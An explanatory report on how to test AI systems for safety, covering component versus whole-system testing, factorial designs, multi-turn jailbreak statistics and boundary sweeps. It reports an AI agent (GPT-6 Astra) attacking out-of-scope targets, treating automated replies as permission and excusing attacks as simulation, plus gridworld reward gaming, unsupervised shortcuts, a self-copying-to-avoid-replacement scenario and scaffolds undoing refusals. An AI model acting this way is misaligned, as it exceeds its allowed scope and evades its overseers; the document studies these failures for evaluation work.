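In August 2025, nearly three years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI published this after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises.

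The audit list includes the number of turns, so an audit could have exposed the gap if the tests were mostly short exchanges. OpenAI did not say how long a conversation had to be before the safeguards weakened, or how often they failed. Measuring the effect of length requires tests of whole conversations. Counting the turns in a single chat would still miss problems that span separate chats. OpenAI said it was researching how to make the model respond appropriately when someone mentions suicide in one chat and then opens another.

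In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). The following month, it reported that an update had cut responses falling short of its standards by 65–80% (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The company put the updated model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

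A later post from OpenAI described safety summaries, which give the model context about risks that become clear only over time. The company reported that with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

These are OpenAI's own measurements. A 39% improvement does not give a failure rate without the starting rate. "Over 95%" implies a failure rate below 5%, but only for conversations chosen to be challenging, not for all long conversations. It is also unclear from the figure how long a "longer" conversation is.

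### Contractors without the biology filters

Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 concerned a condition missing from the audit list, namely the route by which a person reaches the model. The company runs classifiers, separate models that check traffic and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's risk report, these classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models through those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing reached the reviewers.

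Anthropic's earlier documents show how the gap could have escaped notice. On its Responsible Scaling Policy page, Anthropic (2023) added a non-binding plan in October 2024 to apply the standard safeguards to general access, such as the Claude.ai website. Partners who needed different safeguards would go through extra vetting to compensate. The contractors got the weaker safeguards, but outside vendors had vetted them, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was open, rated the risk as very low. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that the earlier one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

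The classifiers on Claude.ai could pass every test even if safeguards were not running on another route into the model. An auditor should therefore add a row for the access route, list every way into the model, including those for staff and contractors, and check that the safeguards are running on each one.

Anthropic looked for harm afterwards by having Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that the contractors and other platform users had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it depends on the model having flagged the right transcripts, since staff read only 92 transcripts themselves.

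The classifier gap ended in April 2026, and Anthropic has raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) also records this change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company was building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls do not apply to contractors. Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports, but it did not request one for the August report.

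## Testing one part, or one behaviour, at a time

A complete AI system can fail in a realistic conversation for many reasons. Component tests narrow these down by isolating part of the system or simplifying the situation. Developers can run the model without its filters, or the search tool without the model. They can also ask the complete medicines assistant one short question about one medicine, which is enough to produce an unsupported dose.

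Developers should say which reduction they made, because a failure in a model without its filters might never have reached a user.

### Taking the system apart

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists the parts that developers commonly build around a model, including retrieval (looking up documents for the model to work from), filters on inputs and outputs, and tools. A model with excellent benchmark scores can still fail once a developer connects it to these parts. When a system underperforms, the institute recommends testing its components. For instance, if an assistant leaks private data, these tests can show whether the leak happens when it uses a tool or when it writes its answer, so the developer knows which safeguard to fix.

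The first step is to name the property that each part supports, which is narrower than the safety property of the whole system. For the medicines assistant:

| Part | What it should do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Find the right formulary entry | Run questions with known entries and count the wrong or missing results |
| Model | State the dose in the entry it receives | Supply stored entries and check the replies |
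| Filter | Block replies with unsupported doses | Supply stored replies, some with wrong doses, and count misses and false alarms |
| System prompt | Make the model consult the formulary | Run the same conversations with and without it |

The stored entries and replies stand in for the parts that the tester has removed. They have to be the same in every run, or they could cause a change in the failure rate. They also have to resemble what the part being tested will receive in the product. In the filter test, invented wrong doses may be easier to catch than the model's own mistakes, so it is better to collect wrong doses that the model has produced.

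Giving the model correct entries shows how it performs when retrieval works perfectly. The tester should then substitute faulty results, such as an error message or the entry for a medicine with a similar name. Singapore AISI warns that tools can return malformed output or become unavailable. A model that copies doses accurately from the right entry may also copy them from the wrong one.

Finally, the tester restores the real parts one at a time and repeats the test after each. Suppose the company does this with conversations of ten turns:

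| Configuration | Conversations with an unsupported dose |
|---|---|
| Model alone, answering from what it learned in training | 6% |
| Model with retrieval, no filter | 2% |
| Model with filter, no retrieval | 1.5% |

All three rates are above the 1% tolerance, but the company's claim is about the complete assistant, so they don't refute it. The company can use them to see how much it would matter if a part stopped working. If someone switched off the filter by accident, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the assistant would fail in 2% of ten-turn conversations.

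Each part's contribution is harder to determine, because its apparent value depends on which parts are already in place. Restoring retrieval lowers the failure rate by 4 percentage points if the company does it first, but by only 1.5 points if it has already restored the filter.

### Testing the combinations

A factorial design avoids this problem by testing every combination of parts. With two parts that can each be on or off, there are four configurations, and with k parts there are 2ᵏ. The company has tested three of its four configurations. It still has to measure the fourth, the complete assistant, because nobody can calculate its rate from the other three without assuming something about how the parts interact.

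AI researchers more often start from the complete system and remove one part at a time, which they call an ablation study. This can badly mislead them when two parts back each other up. Take an invented email agent that must not send anything without its owner's approval. Its system prompt tells it to ask first, and a filter blocks messages that the owner hasn't approved. Its failure rates are:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
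|---|---|---|
| **Without the system prompt** | 20% | 1% |
| **With the system prompt** | 1% | 1% |

Removing either part from the complete agent makes no difference, so an ablation study would suggest that neither matters. A developer who believed this and dropped both would raise the failure rate from 1% to 20%. The factorial design includes the top-left cell, so it exposes the danger. Statisticians measure how far one part's effect depends on another with an interaction term:

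interaction = p(both) − p(prompt only) − p(filter only) + p(neither)

For the email agent, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 20, or 19 percentage points. It would be zero if the prompt had the same effect with and without the filter.

Factorial designs also get more information from each run. Suppose a tester can run 800 conversations to study three parts. An ablation study splits them among four configurations of 200 each, so it estimates each part's effect by comparing 200 conversations with 200 others. A factorial design splits them among eight configurations of 100 each. Each part is present in half of the conversations, so each estimate compares 400 with 400. The ablation study would need 1,600 conversations to make comparisons of that size.

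However, these estimates are averages over the settings of the other parts, so they may not match any product on sale. The email agent's system prompt lowers the failure rate by 19 points without the filter but has no effect with it. The average of 9.5 points is wrong for both versions, so the tester should also publish the failure rate for each configuration.

The number of configurations doubles with each extra part, so five parts make 32. A tester can run a well-chosen half of them, such as the 16 with an odd number of parts switched on, which include the complete system. This half still gives separate estimates of each part's effect and of the interaction between each pair, provided that interactions among three or more parts are negligible. That assumption is often reasonable, but it would fail for three safeguards that all cover for one another.

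### A model without its filters

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a component test of OpenAI's model before its public release. The researchers switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block hacking, to see how the model itself would behave.

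The team told the model to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise and specified which parts of a network were in scope. Earlier attempts had apparently failed, and the model seemed to have internet access that someone had left on by accident. The safety property was that the model should leave everything outside the exercise alone. They ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Other language models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated all the tools, so none of the model's actions could affect a real system.

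Astra sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks, meaning it attacked outside software projects to reach its target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that it tried to deliver harmful code in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer of the scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

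This is strong evidence that Astra's training does not reliably keep it within the scope of such an exercise. It is much weaker evidence about how often Astra would exceed its scope in ordinary work, because the team drew on recent incidents to design scenarios that would bring out the behaviour.

The 29.2% rate was measured with some safeguards disabled, so it is not a failure rate for OpenAI's product. OpenAI describes three layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and detection afterwards. Souly and colleagues say the safeguards they disabled would probably have blocked much of what they saw, but they didn't measure how much. Their results also don't show that the product became less safe between Sol and Astra. Assuming each product's classifiers stop a fixed share of attacks and the model does not try again, the two products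 would be equally safe if Astra's classifiers let through about a fifth as large a share as Sol's (6.3 ÷ 29.2 ≈ 0.22). Running both models with the classifiers on as well as off would complete a factorial design and show whether the product became less safe.

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about which model behaves better. In its simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be right if Astra stays within its limits more often than Sol in everyday coding but less often when it is stuck on a hacking exercise with an apparent way out. A claim that Astra is "safer" or "more dangerous" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test conditions.

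In AISI's test, no person supervised the simulated agent, so whenever the model asked a question, it received the same automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most misbehaviour in early testing, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, and in 44% it treated the automated reply as permission. A real supervisor might have said no, and since Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, the automated reply could have affected Astra's rate without affecting theirs. However, Astra often attacked without asking, and sometimes went ahead after noting that the reply was probably automated. The automated reply is also fairly realistic for the many companies that run agents with nobody watching.

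Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified an attack by saying it was in a simulation. The researchers still find the behaviour concerning, partly because Astra also attacked targets it had described as likely to be real. The instructions excluded those targets whether or not they were real. Astra also sometimes claimed to have found flaws in the simulation that were not there, such as a character missing from a complete code.

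Disabling a model's filters is standard practice in cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic, but it makes the test more dangerous. In an earlier test, in July 2026, UK AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and allowed access to the open internet, and its agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Without the filters, the test harness (the software and tools around the model) has to contain the model. One way to do this is to simulate every tool, as in the Astra test, though that makes the test somewhat less realistic.

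Testers can use the same reduction to measure ability instead of behaviour. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which the institute told models to break into a simulated company network, again with their safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models were following instructions, so the result doesn't show whether they would do this unprompted. The institute had also reduced the network's defences. There were no security staff to respond, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. An error in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

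### The simplest situation that can show a failure

Software engineers write unit tests, which check one small function against a known right answer. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea to language models with a method and tool called CheckList. Researchers at the time mostly measured accuracy on examples they had held back from training, which Ribeiro and colleagues said often overestimates how well a model works. With CheckList, a tester draws up a grid of language abilities, such as understanding negation, and tries up to three types of test on each. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) defines them as follows:

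- A minimum functionality test is a collection of simple examples that check one behaviour.
- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the answer as it was.
- A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction.

In a minimum functionality test, a tester could ask the medicines assistant for the usual adult dose of each of 200 common medicines, one per conversation. An invariance test could replace each brand name with the generic name, or add spelling mistakes, and check that the dose stays the same. A directional test could add that the patient has kidney disease and check that, for medicines that the kidneys remove from the body, the recommended dose stays the same or falls.

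Invariance and directional tests take little work because the tester only needs to know how two answers should compare, not which answer is right. But an assistant that is consistently wrong passes them, as it does with rephrased questions. With a chatbot, the tester also has to repeat both versions and compare failure rates, since a single difference between two replies may be chance.

CheckList exposed critical failures in commercial models and in the best research models of its day. A team behind a commercial sentiment analysis product used it to find new, actionable bugs, even though they had already tested the product extensively. In a separate experiment, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. That is almost 50% more bugs per test, which suggests that CheckList's grid led them to write better tests as well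 as more of them.

CheckList was for models that process text. For agents that act, the classic collection is *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017). A gridworld is a very small video game in which an agent moves from square to square and earns points, called rewards. Leike and colleagues built games for eight safety problems:

| Problem | What the agent should do |
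|---|---|
| Interruption | Leave alone a button that disables its off-switch |
| Side effects | Reach the goal without pushing a box somewhere it can never be moved from |
| Absent supervisor | Avoid a forbidden shortcut even when nobody is there to penalise it |
| Reward gaming | Complete laps of a track instead of going back and forth over one checkpoint for points |
| Self-modification | Avoid whisky that makes its later moves erratic |
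| Changed surroundings | Reach the goal after the lava has moved since training |
| Friends and enemies | Choose well between two boxes, whether a friend, an enemy or chance filled them |
| Safe exploration | Learn the way across an island without entering the water |

In the first four environments, the points do not fully capture what the designers want, so a second score, hidden from the agent, measures that. Leike and colleagues trained two well-known learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily. The programs could earn plenty of points but do badly on the hidden score, for example by taking the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. When the lava moved, they tended to walk into it.

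People who design real systems leave things out of the reward by mistake, and the first four games let them watch the consequences safely. The games can seem unfair, as Leike and colleagues acknowledged, because a program that learns only from points can hardly avoid something the points do not penalise. The larger limitation is that passing in a grid of a few dozen squares shows very little about how an agent would behave anywhere else.

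More recent tests apply the same ideas to language models. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises two from 2026. RealityTest checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. This is close to a minimum functionality test, although it covers five languages and both text and speech, and bases its questions on those of real users. *Ask Don't Tell* studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and found that it varies with how the user phrases the input, which CheckList would class as failing an invariance test.

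The Astra report includes what amounts to a directional test. Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most misbehaviour, the most severe form fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The change was in the expected direction and far too large to be chance, so vague instructions probably explain much of the original rate, though they can't explain the four runs in which Astra attacked despite the added sentence.

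Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied the situation more systematically. They measured how 12 features of a model's environment affect its tendency to act without permission, and used a statistical model to estimate the size of each effect. Six of the features are strategic and six are not, which helps show how far strategic considerations explain the behaviour. The work partly responds to a criticism, described in UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, that researchers find alarming behaviour by deliberately looking for it. Järviniemi and colleagues also took precautions against circular analysis, in which researchers choose scenarios because they produced a striking result and then use the same data to measure how striking it is.

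These tests are less minimal than a gridworld because a language model, unlike A2C, may recognise a bare, artificial situation as a test and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The tester therefore wants a situation simple enough to interpret and realistic enough to be convincing. One compromise is to keep the realistic detail and change only a few features at a time. The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) did this in simulated work settings, varying the purpose of the research, the type of task, whether the model faced replacement, and how much freedom it had. None of the models studied could reliably distinguish the resulting records from those of real use.

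## Going from parts to the whole system

The company behind the medicines assistant has tested ten-turn conversations with the model alone, with retrieval added and with the filter added, but not yet with both safeguards together. It might want to calculate the complete assistant's failure rate from these results instead of running another test.

### Multiplying failure rates

The filter cuts failures from 6% to 1.5%, so it misses a quarter of them. With retrieval on, the model fails in 2% of conversations. If the filter misses a quarter of those failures too, the complete assistant should fail in 0.5% of conversations (2% × 25%). When the company tests the complete assistant, it measures a failure rate of 0.8%.

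The prediction was too low because the failures that survive retrieval are harder for the filter to catch. Suppose the model makes two kinds of mistake. An obvious mistake is a dose that appears nowhere in the formulary. A subtle mistake is a dose that the formulary does give, but for a different purpose or patient. Retrieval prevents most of the obvious mistakes, because the model no longer has to remember the numbers, but only a third of the subtle ones. The filter has the same weakness: it misses 10% of obvious mistakes and 60% of subtle ones. In 10,000 conversations, the failures are:

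| Configuration | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| With retrieval only | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| With filter only | 42 | 108 | 150 |
| With both | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The filter is just as good at catching each kind of mistake whether or not retrieval is on. Turning retrieval on still raises its overall miss rate from 25% (150 of 600) to 40% (80 of 200), because subtle mistakes, which the filter misses more often, make up 30% of the failures without retrieval and 60% with it.

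The general rule uses conditional probabilities. Let A be the event that the model with retrieval gives an unsupported dose, and B the event that the filter misses it. Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. Here it is 40%, which gives 2% × 40% = 0.8%. For n safeguards in a row, with Fᵢ meaning that safeguard i misses the failure, the probability that a failure gets past them all is

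P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₙ | F₁ and … and Fₙ₋₁)

The company should measure each safeguard's miss rate on failures that got past all the earlier safeguards. Multiplying miss rates from separate tests gives the correct overall rate only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the next. That is a risky assumption when two safeguards rely on the same formulary, or when the same company trained both on similar data.

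A factorial design lets a tester check for independence:

R = [p(both) × p(neither)] / [p(retrieval only) × p(filter only)]

R is 1 if the safeguards are independent, and above 1 if they tend to miss the same failures. For the medicines assistant, R is (0.8 × 6) / (2 × 1.5), or 1.6. The interaction term used for the email agent doesn't test whether safeguards are independent, because it compares differences instead of ratios. For the medicines assistant, it would be 3 percentage points even if the safeguards were independent.

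Without testing the complete assistant, the company could have worked out only a range for its failure rate. If neither safeguard creates new failures, the two together can't do worse than the better one alone, so the rate had to be between 0 and 1.5%. The 1% tolerance is inside that range, so the component results could not have settled whether the company's claim held at ten turns.

### When component results are enough

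Component results can support a claim about the whole system if the system fails only when at least one of its parts fails. The system's failure rate is then no higher than the sum of the parts' failure rates, whether or not the parts are independent:

P(system fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If retrieval supplies a wrong entry in 1.2% of ten-turn conversations and the model misstates the dose from a correct entry in 1.1%, the model with retrieval should fail in at most 2.3% of conversations. The measured failure rate of 2% is consistent with this limit.

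This argument holds only if the component tests use inputs like those in the real product and every possible failure belongs to some part. The second condition is harder to guarantee. Suppose a woman mentions in her second message that she is pregnant, and in her ninth asks how much of a painkiller she can take. The model requests the usual adult entry, retrieval finds that entry, and the model copies the dose correctly. Each part has done what its test required, but the formulary may not support that dose in pregnancy. The system lost track of the second message, and the company had not made any part responsible for remembering it.

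### Five mismatches

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, describe five mismatches between the assumptions of simple component testing and how AI agents behave. An agent here is a system that works through many steps, for example by planning, using tools or keeping a memory.

| Mismatch | What component testing assumes | What happens with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | Repeating a test gives the same or a predictably equivalent result | The same starting point can lead to different sequences of actions |
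| Decomposition | Tests of the parts, plus a limited set of tests of their connections, support a claim about the whole | Failures often arise from how planning, memory, tools, users and other agents combine |
| Specification | Requirements are explicit statements about inputs and outputs | Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are incomplete and depend on context |
| Environment | Testers can hold the operating conditions steady | Outside services, data and people's responses change |
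| Time | Developers can establish correctness before release | Behaviour can drift as memory, software and ways of working change |

The pregnant woman's conversation is an example of the decomposition mismatch, which is the strongest reason to test the whole system. The other mismatches also apply to many whole-system tests. A tester who runs the complete assistant once, against a vague requirement, in a laboratory where the formulary never goes offline, has the same problems as someone testing the filter alone. Mirto and colleagues accept that component tests are still necessary, and that classical engineering practice is more sophisticated than the assumptions in their table.

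They also mapped the research literature, narrowing 4,767 records to 262 papers. Of these, 105 were mainly about agents' behaviour and only 14 about temporal validity, meaning whether a system remains acceptable over time. This suggests that few researchers have studied the time mismatch, but it doesn't show how often agents drift.

Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that one reviewer did all the screening for their map and that nobody assessed the quality of the papers, so the counts measure how much researchers have written, not how strong their evidence is. The search may also have influenced the counts, because the query for one database included terms specific to the categories the team later counted. Their case studies in medicine, industry and transport use constructed defects, so they illustrate the mismatches but don't show how common the mismatches are. The five mismatches are therefore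 best used as a checklist.

### Answers about a scenario and actions in one

A simple way to test how a model might behave as an agent is to describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on that model behaves. They compare these tests with personality questionnaires, which are useful only if people who report being outgoing also behave that way.

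Their target is an assumption they call scaffold-generalization. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it information, carrying out its commands and organising its planning. The assumption is that a model's answers to short descriptions will match its behaviour in real situations once it has a scaffold. They give four reasons for doubt:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire supplies a short description with the relevant facts picked out. An agent has to find those facts among emails, files and messages.
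- **Outputs.** The model usually chooses from a few suggested answers, while an agent can take any action its tools allow.
- **Interactions.** The questionnaire ends with the answer, but an agent's actions change its surroundings, and it then has to respond to the changes.
- **Internal processing.** The scaffold structures the model's reasoning and planning, so the model may reach its decision differently.

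In one example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent in the same position receives a jumble of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email that mentions an upgrade. Nobody tells it that the upgrade means replacement or that copying is possible. A model that answers "no" to the questionnaire has rejected an option it was given, which is weak evidence about what it would do if it came up with the idea itself.

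These differences show that a model's actions could differ from its answers, but not that they usually do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the matter an open empirical question. A defender of questionnaires could add that the same model produces both the answers and the actions, so some of its tendencies will probably appear in both.

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested the closely related assumption that a model which refuses harmful requests in chat will still refuse them inside a scaffold. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to each of four OpenAI models, both without a scaffold and inside each of five scaffolds built for scientific research. They sent each request three times and counted a failure if GPT-5.5 judged any of the three replies harmful.

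GPT-5.2 alone failed on 2% of direct requests, which made no attempt to trick the model. It failed on 20% inside the scaffold ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. The scaffold STELLA made no difference. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, did no worse on direct requests inside any of the five scaffolds than it did alone, so scaffolds don't always weaken refusals.

The differences were often larger under an automated attack that adapts to the system's replies. These are the success rates for three of the models and two of the scaffolds:

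| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56% | 2% | 2% |
| Inside CACTUS | 36% | 60% | 24% |
| Inside DrugAgent | 58% | 38% | 8% |

A developer choosing between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 from the first row would pick GPT-5.5, which did worse than GPT-5.2 with CACTUS. The first row also shows no clear difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, although GPT-5.5 failed far more often in both scaffolds. Testing the model alone therefore gave the wrong failure rates and, in some cases, the wrong ranking.

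Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once for each combination, and each of the 50 requests counts for 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. A rise from 2% to 60% is far too large to be chance. The requests were for information, so the judge graded what the agents wrote and not any action in a laboratory, and chemists did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. The study is good evidence that a scaffold can undo a model's refusals, but it is weaker evidence about questionnaires, because the model in chat was responding to a real request and not predicting its own behaviour.

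Simplified tests may be a reasonable way to compare models even when their failure rates are wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models behaved differently in a fixed evaluation than in real use, but those that scored better in the evaluation still tended to do better in real use. However, the chemistry results show that a developer should check the ranking in its own product.

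### One message and a whole conversation

Another common simplification is to test a model on single messages. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists questions about drug doses among requests that are meant to be harmless but carry a high risk of unintended harm. It describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. If a woman says in her second message that she is pregnant and asks about a dose in her ninth, the result of the evaluation depends on whether the input includes the second message.

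Anthropic recommends testing longer conversations because people often extract harmful information gradually. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". According to Business Standard, Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes, and fails the conversation if any reply is inappropriate. The medicines company counts failures the same way. Unlike a simulated user, a fixed script can't adapt, so its fifth message may make no sense after the model's fourth reply.

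The largest quantitative comparison here is Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models from five developers. Each model received 2,006 single-message attacks, and the 15 together received 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models are vulnerable.

| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
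|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 looked nearly as resistant to attack as Claude Opus 4.5 on single messages, but in conversations attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often. Single messages also understated the effect of turning on Grok's reasoning, which lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points for single messages and about 45 in conversations. In an earlier study of eight open-weight models, Cisco found that attacks succeeded two to ten times as often in conversations as in single messages.

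By contrast, attacks on the three Amazon models succeeded less often in conversations than in single turns. This counts against the suspicion that Cisco arranged the tests to make every model look worse over several turns. But an attacker with several turns can always open with whatever works in one, so extra turns can't make a model harder to attack. The single-turn attacks must have been better suited to the Amazon models than the multi-turn ones were. The gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates therefore reflects the choice of attacks as well as the length of the conversation, and Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal.

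They also tested the models without system prompts or content filters, and chose many of the prompts because they were likely to succeed, so their rates don't measure how often products fail in ordinary use. The multi-turn figure is a share of attacks, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks each, so it can't be compared directly with the medicines assistant's 0.8% of conversations. The results still show that a low single-turn rate does not guarantee a low multi-turn rate.

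*CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, is better designed to isolate the effect of dialogue length. It generates each of its 1,300 dialogues anew at one, three, five and seven turns, with another model playing the user. The tested model does not receive the safety category or the grading criteria.

### Finding the cause

Whole-system tests seldom show why a system failed. Lee and colleagues found that the DrugAgent scaffold greatly weakened GPT-5.2's refusals, but they do not know whether the cause was the scaffold's instructions, the extra context, the tools or the repeated calls to the model. They could tell that the scaffold was involved only because they had also tested the model alone. They say researchers will have to vary the scaffold's parts separately to find the cause.

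The medicines company has the same problem with its 0.8%. If its engineers spent months teaching the filter to catch every obvious mistake, the failure rate would fall only to 0.72%, because obvious mistakes account for 8 of the 80 remaining failures. Halving the filter's miss rate for subtle mistakes, from 60% to 30%, would lower the failure rate to 0.44%. Testing the filter on each kind of mistake would show the engineers this difference, which they can't see from the overall rate.

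Singapore AISI recommends reading the logs of failed runs, particularly for agents and long conversations. Engineers can see in a log where a wrong dose first appeared, but not whether a different filter would have stopped it. To find that out, they can save the 200 failures that got past retrieval and run each new version of the filter on them. This is much less work than running another 10,000 conversations to produce about 80 failures, most of a kind they already know.

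The saved failures can't show what happens after the filter blocks a reply. The user may rephrase the question, and the second answer may get through. The company therefore has to test the complete assistant again before releasing the new filter. Lee and colleagues recommend doing the same after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the software that coordinates them. Before each test, it helps to write down the failure rate that the component tests predict. If the measured rate is clearly higher, as it was here at 0.8% against a predicted 0.5%, the engineers know to look for some way the parts affect one another that they have missed.

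## Locating the point where a safety property starts to fail

The complete medicines assistant gives an unsupported dose in 0.8% of ten-turn conversations, which is within the 1% tolerance. But the company claims that it stays within the tolerance for up to 20 turns, which a ten-turn test can't show. The company has to test up to 20 turns and beyond to find where the failure rate passes 1%. The methods that take the least work check limits that somebody has already written down, while those that take more work can find limits that nobody knew about.

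### Testing around a written limit

In a boundary-value test, the tester tries conditions just inside a limit, on it and just outside it. For the assistant's limit of 20 turns, the tester would run conversations of 19, 20 and 21 turns. If an adult is anyone aged 18 or over, the patients should be 19, 18 and 17. For a limit without a number, the tester has to invent suitable cases, which could include one conversation with a single sentence in Polish and another in which the user switches to Polish halfway through. With three tests for each of its four limits, the company has only 12 conditions to try.

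The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes a broader version, in which testers approach or cross the edges of the operational design domain and measure how performance declines. It warns that choosing the right edges takes expertise, and that the results may not hold in untested conditions.

Boundary-value tests come from ordinary programming. If a programmer types "if the age is more than 18" instead of "if the age is at least 18", testing an age of exactly 18 will reveal the mistake. A language model contains no such instruction about the twentieth turn of a conversation, so its failure rates at 19, 20 and 21 turns will probably be almost the same. The method works best where a rule requires the system to behave differently on each side of a threshold.

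Customer-service agents have many rules of this kind. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that writes boundary tests for these rules. In one example, a bank's agent may change an account only after the customer correctly gives two of four personal details. One test supplies two details and another supplies one, and the agent passes both only if it makes the change in the first and refuses in the second. The tool has no access to the agent's instructions, so it infers the rules from the agent's replies, for instance when the agent explains a refusal.

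The researchers planted eight faults in an airline agent and eight in a retail agent. Their new tool detected all eight airline faults and four retail faults, while an earlier tool, AgentEval, detected five and two. AgentEval wrote fewer than a third as many tests, so each of its tests may have been just as good. The new tool also assumes that the agent mostly obeys its rules while the tool is learning them. If an agent consistently applied a wrong rule, the tool could mistake it for the right one.

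### Sweeping one condition

A boundary sweep shows how the failure rate changes along a whole range. The company runs 10,000 conversations at each of four lengths, keeping the types of question and patient the same:

| Turns | Conversations with an unsupported dose | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 40 | 150 | 1.5% |
| 80 | 320 | 3.2% |

To estimate the rates in between, the company fits a curve. A straight line through the rates would eventually go below 0% or above 100%, so statisticians usually fit the line to the log-odds instead. The odds of failure are p/(1 − p), the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. If n is the number of turns, the fitted line is roughly

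ln(p / (1 − p)) = −5.0 + 0.02n

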